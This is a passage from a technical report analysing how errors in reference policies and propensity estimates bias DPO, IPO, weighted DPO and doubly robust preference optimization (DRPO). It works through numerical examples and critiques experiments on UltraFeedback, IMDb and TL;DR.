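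Wu and Choudhury acknowledge this kind of shortcut, giving an example in which the model confuses fruit with vegetables, and suggest more varied target data as a remedy. Their theorem offers little protection against it. The theorem bounds the target error by the source error plus a multiple of the distance between the two sets of responses, but training shrinks the distance between their embeddings, which can reach zero however different the responses are. They also warn that training against a critic can be unstable. An analyst with a few hundred new judgments on the policy's own responses could use them to check whether the adapted reward model ranks those responses correctly.

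## How propensity errors bias DPO-style objectives

The DPO loss contains the reference policy's probabilities but not the behavior policy's, so whether a propensity error can bias the loss depends partly on what the reference policy represents.

### Anchor or generator?

In the original derivation, π_ref is an anchor that the developer chooses. It doesn't estimate anything, so using a checkpoint that wrote none of the responses may be a poor choice but isn't a propensity error. Choosing a different anchor would change the goal of training, much as changing β would.

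Xu and colleagues instead use π_ref for the policy that generated the responses. In their analysis of DRPO, they compare the true π_ref with the analyst's estimate, which can be wrong. They analyze DPO the same way and conclude that it is sensitive to errors in the reference policy.

With a public dataset, the anchor and the generator are usually different models, so a warning about a misspecified reference policy could refer to a bad anchor, a bad estimate of μ, or both. An analyst who wants the trained policy to stay close to the data may fit a surrogate to the responses and use it as the anchor. The surrogate's errors then enter the DPO loss.

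### A change in the reference passes straight into the policy

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, write the exact solution behind DPO in terms of a single pair:

log( π_opt(y_w|x) / π_opt(y_l|x) ) = log( π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) + ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) ) / β

The trained policy's log-ratio is the reference's log-ratio plus a shift determined by the reward gap, so any change in the reference's log-ratio changes the trained policy's by the same amount.

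Suppose β is 0.1 and the better response leads by 0.5 in reward, so people prefer it 62% of the time. The last term, 0.5/β, is then 5 nats. If the reference gives the two responses equal probability, the trained policy makes the better one about 148 times as likely as the other. If the reference's log-ratio shifts by 10 nats toward the worse response, the trained policy's log-ratio falls to −5 nats, and it favors the worse response by the same factor.

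The training loss doesn't indicate that the policy ranks the pair in the wrong order, because DPO's implied reward gap is exactly right. The gap is β times the difference between the two log-ratios, or 0.1 × (−5 − (−10)) = 0.5.

Ten nats is not a large change for a long response. Over 300 tokens it is 0.033 nats per token, not much more than the numerical gaps researchers have measured for some 8-bit samplers. However, only the difference between the two responses' errors affects a DPO-style objective. Suppose the reference scores are too low by 0.02 nats per token, and the responses have 300 and 200 tokens. The errors are then 6 and 4 nats, so the policy's log-ratio moves by 2 nats toward the shorter response. In an importance weight for the same pair, these errors would add up to 10 nats.

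### How the behavior policy matters without appearing in the loss

The behavior policy determines which pairs the DPO loss averages over. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that DPO's exact solution does not depend on how the responses were sampled if the Bradley–Terry model holds, the trained policy can represent any distribution, and every response has some chance of being sampled.

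*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) proves that DPO reshapes the reference policy according to the ratio of the chosen responses' distribution to the rejected responses' distribution, whether or not preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. The section on classifiers showed that when responses are drawn independently from the behavior policy μ, the propensity cancels from this ratio and leaves only the response's average win rate. Because that win rate is against other responses from μ, the behavior policy still affects the ratio by determining which responses each one is compared with.

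The effect is easiest to calculate for IPO, which doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model. In this report's notation, the solution that Chen, He and colleagues analyze is

π_opt(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( W(y)/β )

where W(y) is the chance that y beats a fresh draw from μ. The two policies have separate roles here, with π_ref as the anchor and μ as the source of opponents.

Suppose people prefer A to B 55% of the time, A to C 55% of the time, and B to C 95% of the time. If the reference policy is uniform, IPO ranks A above B only when C makes up less than a ninth of the responses, because B beats C by much more than A does. Now suppose the target policy gives C 6% of the responses, but the analyst estimates C's propensity at a third of its true value. Weighting then raises C's share to about 16%, and IPO ranks B first.

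Chen, He and colleagues prove that this reversal can't happen with IPO, whatever the sampling distribution, if preferences never get weaker as two responses get further apart in the ranking. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies this condition, but the example doesn't because A beats C by a smaller margin than B does. Even when the policy ranks responses correctly, the sampling distribution can change how strongly it favors the best ones.

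### When pair frequencies decide what DPO learns

Pair frequencies also matter when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right but the policy is too limited to represent the solution. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that DPO then finds the closest fit to the true preferences that the policy can represent, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

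In their example, a prompt has three responses with rewards of 3, 2 and 1. Call them Best, Middle and Worst. The reference policy is uniform, and the trained policy has a single adjustable number, θ:

π_θ(Best) = e^(−θ)/Z, π_θ(Middle) = e^θ/Z, π_θ(Worst) = 1/Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The policy can't make Middle more likely relative to Worst without making Best less likely relative to Worst. Comparisons of Middle with Worst therefore push θ up, while comparisons that include Best push it down.

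The table shows the DPO solution for β = 1 with unlimited data. Before training, θ is 0, Best has a probability of 33%, and the average reward is 2.00.

| Middle–Worst comparisons, relative to each other pair | θ | Probability of Best | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally common | −0.43 | 48% | 2.17 |
| 3.6 times as common | 0 | 33% | 2.00 |
| 10 times as common | 0.40 | 21% | 1.90 |

In the last row, DPO makes the best response less likely and lowers the average reward, although every preference probability is correct. Gopalan and colleagues point out that better coverage wouldn't help, since the reference policy already gives every response probability one third. Two-stage RLHF with an accurate reward model would not lower the average reward here, because it could leave the policy unchanged.

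Weights based on inaccurate propensity estimates can have the same effect as unbalanced data. Suppose correct weights would make the three pairs equally common, but the estimated propensity of Best is four times too high, an error of only 1.4 nats in the log-propensity. Both pairs that include Best then get a quarter of their proper weight, so the Middle–Worst pair counts four times as much as either of them. That is past the tipping point of 3.6, so DPO moves away from Best.

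Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which gives each response in the data an extra adjustable number so that the implied rewards can match preferences the policy alone can't represent. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on a binarized version of UltraFeedback. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO.

AuxDPO uses no importance weights, but it still depends on the behavior policy μ. In theory, the penalty that restricts its extra numbers is an average over responses from the reference policy. In practice, AuxDPO averages over the responses in the dataset, as though the reference model had written them. That assumption is generally false for UltraFeedback, and correcting the average would require weighting each response by π_ref/μ.

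### Weighted DPO

To make the recorded pairs represent pairs from a target policy π, the analyst can weight each term of the DPO loss:

L(θ) = −average of w · log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

with w = π(y_w|x) π(y_l|x) / ( μ̂(y_w|x) μ̂(y_l|x) )

This form assumes the two responses were drawn independently. If π is the model in training, the software should treat w as a constant at each step, as in WPO. The WPO weights from Zhou and colleagues do not contain μ̂, so errors in estimated propensities do not affect them.

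Errors in μ̂ and in π_ref have very different effects. The table compares a 3-nat error in each, affecting one response in a pair, with β = 0.1:

| | Error in the reference score | Error in the propensity |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the loss | Inside log σ, multiplied by β | Outside log σ, multiplying the whole term |
| Effect on the pair's first update | About 15% larger or smaller | 20 times larger or smaller |
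| Effect on the exact solution | Log-ratio moves by 3 nats | None |
| If both responses have the same error | The errors cancel | The errors add up to 6 nats |

The third row applies when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and the policy can represent the solution. Under these assumptions, as with reward models, weights that are wrong but still positive add noise without changing the limit. The last two examples show what happens when either assumption fails.

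The weights can also change a lot during training, even with perfect propensities. In the DPO example from the first section, training raised the winner's log-probability by 2 and lowered the loser's by 1, which would multiply the pair's weight by e, or about 2.7. But DPO can lower the probability of both responses while widening the gap between them. If both log-probabilities fall by 5 nats, the pair's weight drops by a factor of about 22,000, and the pair contributes almost nothing to the loss.

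### How far reference policies disagree with preference data

Yang and colleagues measured reference log-ratios for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the UltraFeedback-ArmoRM dataset and found a standard deviation of 46.69 nats. RLHF's exact solution adds the reward gap divided by β to each log-ratio, but with β = 0.1 this term averaged only 0.20. In 45.5% of pairs, the reference model favored the rejected response by at least as much as the reward term favored the chosen one, so the exact solution would not prefer the chosen response.

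Log-probabilities vary greatly with length, so two responses written by the same model can easily differ by 47 nats under that model. At an average of 0.36 nats per token, for example, a 400-token response has a log-probability 36 nats lower than a 300-token one. A spread of 47 nats therefore doesn't mean that the reference model is a poor estimate of the behavior policy.

The reward term may also be larger than the study suggests. With β = 0.1, an average term of 0.20 nats means an average reward gap of 0.02. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chosen response would then win only 50.5% of the time, so the reward scores are probably on a different scale. Still, even a tenfold increase would raise the average term only to 2 nats, which is small next to a spread of 47.

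Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF have the same objective only if RLHF's solution prefers the chosen response in every pair. This seems too strong. They acknowledge that the algebra behind DPO holds whichever response the solution prefers, but argue that DPO always pushes the chosen response's log-ratio higher, without limit. That is true of a pair with a single recorded verdict. But if people's verdicts vary as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, the average loss is lowest at a finite log-ratio, which is the RLHF solution. The practical concern is still reasonable, since most datasets record only one verdict per pair.

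Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, found a similar share on UltraFeedback itself. They computed log-ratios for three references based on Llama-3-8B, and even the strongest favored the rejected response in about 45% of pairs. Their method, HyPO, replaces the reference's log-ratio with 0 in those pairs. If β is 1, the reference's log-ratio is −3 and the policy's is −1, the policy still prefers the rejected response, but DPO's update is only 12% of its maximum size. With HyPO, it is 73%.

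HyPO makes sense only if the reference is a chosen anchor that the developer is free to adjust. A negative log-ratio in a propensity estimate may be accurate, because behavior policies are often more likely to produce the worse response than the better one. Replacing it with 0, as HyPO does, would then introduce an error.

### Training with deliberately bad references

Yang and colleagues also tested DPO with references that they had made worse on purpose. They set aside 20%, 30% or 40% of the pairs, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected responses in that portion, and used the result as the reference. They then trained on the remaining pairs with DPO and with their own method, constrained preference optimization (CPO), which adds a margin to the DPO loss. The last two columns give AlpacaEval 2 win rates, adjusted for length:

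| Pairs set aside | Pairs where the reference favors the rejected response | DPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 53.2% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 56.9% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 60.1% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

CPO did much better than DPO with every bad reference, but it was still affected, since it scored 34.0% with the original reference and the same judge. Yang and colleagues don't report DPO's score with that reference and judge, so it is unclear how much DPO declined.

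This experiment tests the quality of the reference policy. It has no bearing on how to estimate propensities, because the team did not estimate μ or weight any pairs. Training also started from the damaged model, so a low score could come from either the bad starting point or the bad reference. Using more pairs to damage the reference also left fewer for training. The team could have isolated the effect of the reference by starting every run from the original checkpoint, training on the same pairs, and using the damaged model only as π_ref.

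CPO also divides by probabilities, because its margin contains 1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x). At Yang and colleagues' setting, responses with a probability of 10⁻³¹ would give a margin of around 10³⁰, so a working version presumably rescales these probabilities. This is worth checking in the code before using CPO with long responses.

### DRPO's estimator

DRPO is the clearest case of a DPO alternative in which the propensity really is a denominator. It aims to maximize the target policy's total preference, which is the chance that a response from π beats a response from μ. For a recorded pair y₁ and y₂, let Z be 1 if the judge preferred y₁ and 0 otherwise, and let ĝ(y,y′) be a preference model's estimate of the chance that y beats y′. Xu and colleagues estimate the total preference by averaging

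½ · [ average of ĝ(y,y₁) + ĝ(y,y₂) over fresh y from π ] + ½ · [ π(y₁|x)/μ̂(y₁|x) − π(y₂|x)/μ̂(y₂|x) ] · ( Z − ĝ(y₁,y₂) )

over the dataset. The first part uses the preference model to compare new responses with recorded ones. The second part corrects it using the preference model's errors on the recorded pairs, weighted toward responses that the target policy favors. If ĝ is right, those errors average zero whatever the weights are. If μ̂ is right, the weighted errors exactly offset the bias in the first part.

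The two-response example from the first section, where the target policy gives A and B probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, shows both kinds of protection. Suppose people prefer B to A 70% of the time, which makes the true total preference 0.58. With unlimited data, DRPO's estimate is:

| Preference model: chance that B beats A | Estimated propensities of A and B | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (correct) | 0.9 and 0.1 (wrong) | 0.58 |
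| 50% (wrong) | 0.8 and 0.2 (correct) | 0.58 |
| 60% (wrong) | 0.9 and 0.1 (wrong) | 0.63 |
| 50% (wrong) | 0.9 and 0.1 (wrong) | 0.68 |

The bias depends on the product of the propensity error and the preference model's error. With the wrong propensities, halving the preference model's error from 20 points to 10 therefore halves the error in the estimate, from 0.10 to 0.05.

DRPO trains a policy by maximizing this estimate minus a penalty for departing from the anchor. The code from Xu and colleagues also uses μ̂ as the anchor, so changing μ̂ changes both the correction and the penalty. An analyst with a public dataset can instead choose a π_ref for the penalty.

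### Where reference error enters the bounds

Xu and colleagues compare three methods by how far the trained policy's average reward can fall below the best possible, assuming the Bradley–Terry model. With constant factors left out, the bounds are:

| Method | Bound on the shortfall |
|---|---|
| DRPO | β + √(v/n) + v/n + ‖μ̂/μ − 1‖ · ‖r̂ − r‖ |
| Reward model followed by reinforcement learning | β + √(v/n) + v/n + ‖r̂ − r‖ |
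| DPO | e^(−c/β) + √(v/n)/β + ‖μ̂/μ − 1‖ |

Here n is the number of pairs, v measures the complexity of the set of policies, r̂ is the estimated reward, and c is the smallest gap in reward between the best response and the runner-up. The double bars mean a root-mean-square error. The error in DPO's bound has a stricter definition and is at least as large as the one in DRPO's.

Reference error enters DPO's bound directly, whereas in DRPO's bound it is multiplied by the error in the reward. If both errors are 0.1, their product is 0.01. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward determines the preference model. Without Bradley–Terry, DRPO has a similar bound on the shortfall in total preference, which uses the preference model's error instead of the reward's.

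The DPO bound describes a worst case. If the policy can represent any distribution, DPO recovers the reward differences exactly, whichever reference it uses. As β shrinks, its solution then concentrates on the best response, and the effect of the reference disappears. Xu and colleagues assume only that the policy class contains the solution for the true reference, so it may not contain the solution for the estimated one. They note that a fixed error in the reference can then leave a shortfall that more data won't remove.

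None of these bounds guarantees much for long responses. If every propensity is 3 nats too high, the relative error μ̂/μ − 1 is 19. Multiplying it by a preference error of 0.1 gives 1.9, but two win probabilities can't differ by more than 1. If every propensity is 3 nats too low, the relative error is only −0.95, even though the weights are 20 times too large. The proof accounts for these larger weights with an upper limit on π/μ̂, which multiplies the whole product. For DPO, the proof requires every response to have at least some minimum probability, and the bound is inversely proportional to that minimum, so a minimum of 10⁻³¹ would multiply the bound by 10³¹.

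The root-mean-square errors can also be small even when the important errors are large, because they are averages over responses from μ. The target policy may favor responses that μ seldom produced, where a surrogate tends to be least accurate and the preference model has had few training examples.

### A wrong denominator on movie reviews

Xu and colleagues tested the estimator on IMDb movie reviews, where they knew both the policy that generated the responses and the rule used to judge them. They fine-tuned a language model on 25,000 reviews and used it to generate pairs of continuations from five-word openings. A sentiment classifier supplied the preference probabilities. They then trained a target policy with DPO and sampled from both policies to find the target policy's true total preference, which was 0.681.

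For the wrong reference, they used the base model from before fine-tuning. For the wrong preference model, they used random numbers between 0 and 1. The table gives mean squared errors for the version with a 7-billion-parameter model:

| Number of pairs | Both correct | Wrong preference model | Wrong reference | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0022 | 0.0249 | 0.0669 | 0.2652 |
| 1,000 | 0.0012 | 0.0188 | 0.0214 | 0.0693 |
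| 2,000 | 0.0007 | 0.0168 | 0.0134 | 0.0433 |
| 3,000 | 0.0004 | 0.0166 | 0.0084 | 0.0460 |

This tests the effect of a wrong propensity, because the reference here is the policy that generated the responses. When the preference model was correct, the error from the wrong reference kept falling as the data grew, as the theory predicts. Double robustness is a large-sample guarantee, however, and at 500 pairs the error was 30 times what it was when both the preference model and the reference were correct.

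When the preference model is wrong, the results match the theory less well. With correct propensities, the error should fall roughly in inverse proportion to the number of pairs, so six times the data should reduce it from 0.0249 to about 0.004, but it leveled off near 0.017. A likely reason is that Xu and colleagues clipped the importance ratio at 100 in this case, and a clipped ratio no longer fully offsets the preference model's bias.

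With both models wrong, the estimate was worse than always answering 0.5, assuming the true value for the 7-billion-parameter version was also about 0.68. That constant answer would have had a mean squared error of 0.033, lower than the last column at every sample size.

### Do the TL;DR results isolate reference error?

Xu and colleagues also trained policies on the TL;DR summaries, using a reference policy they consider misspecified because its training data was filtered. When GPT-4o-mini judged the summaries, DRPO with a Bradley–Terry preference model clearly beat DPO and ordinary RLHF. It also beat seven DPO variants, with win rates from 57.5% to 98.5%. Xu and colleagues suggest the misspecified reference probably contributed to the weaker results of DPO and its variants.

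The experiment can't confirm this, because every method that needed a reference used the same one, and no run used a better one. DRPO also has a separate preference model and samples three new responses per prompt from the policy being trained, while DPO learns only from the recorded pairs. Either difference could explain the gain.

Results for two of the baselines suggest that reference error alone doesn't explain why the baselines lost to DRPO. ORPO and contrastive preference optimization (another method called "CPO") don't use a reference policy, so a bad reference can't have hurt them. ORPO came closest to DRPO, losing 57.5% of comparisons, which fits the idea that reference error held back the others. But contrastive preference optimization lost 90%, more than most of the methods that use a reference.

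Clipping also limits how much the propensities could have mattered. In training, Xu and colleagues kept every ratio π/μ̂ between 0.04 and 2.5. This range is narrow for whole responses, though they describe it as fairly wide. The ratio reaches the upper limit when a response's log-probability is 0.9 nats higher under π than under μ̂, which is an average of 0.009 nats per token for a 100-token summary. Many ratios were probably at one limit or the other, whatever the correct values were.

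On HH, where the denominator came from a surrogate, the same version of DRPO did about as well as DPO. One would expect this if DRPO's advantage on TL;DR came from a bad reference, but the tasks and base models also differ. A cleaner test would start with pairs from a known model and train DRPO several times with increasingly inaccurate denominators, keeping the anchor, preference model and starting checkpoint the same.

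### What protects DRPO when both models are wrong?

No guarantee covers this case. If both models are nearly right, the product of their errors may be small enough to ignore, but if the propensities are off by several nats, the correction can increase the error. In the two-response example, the preference model that gives B a 50% chance alone produces an estimate of 0.50, which is 0.08 too low. Correcting it with the wrong propensities makes the estimate 0.10 too high.

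Clipping and the penalty limit how far a wrong estimate can move the policy, but they don't remove the bias. VRPO (Ye et al.) has the same problem because it also relies on an accurate reference policy.

Binarized UltraFeedback could make both DRPO's propensity model and its preference model inaccurate. The dataset's pairs aren't independent draws from one policy, and selecting them by noisy scores biases the preference labels. A preference model trained on those labels learns the bias, and DRPO's correction term can't remove it because the correction uses the same labels.

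The analyst can at least compute the estimate with and without the correction. In large samples, a clear difference between the two estimates means that the preference model is wrong, the propensities are wrong, or both. It doesn't show which estimate is closer to the truth, and to find that out the analyst needs new judgments on the target policy's responses.
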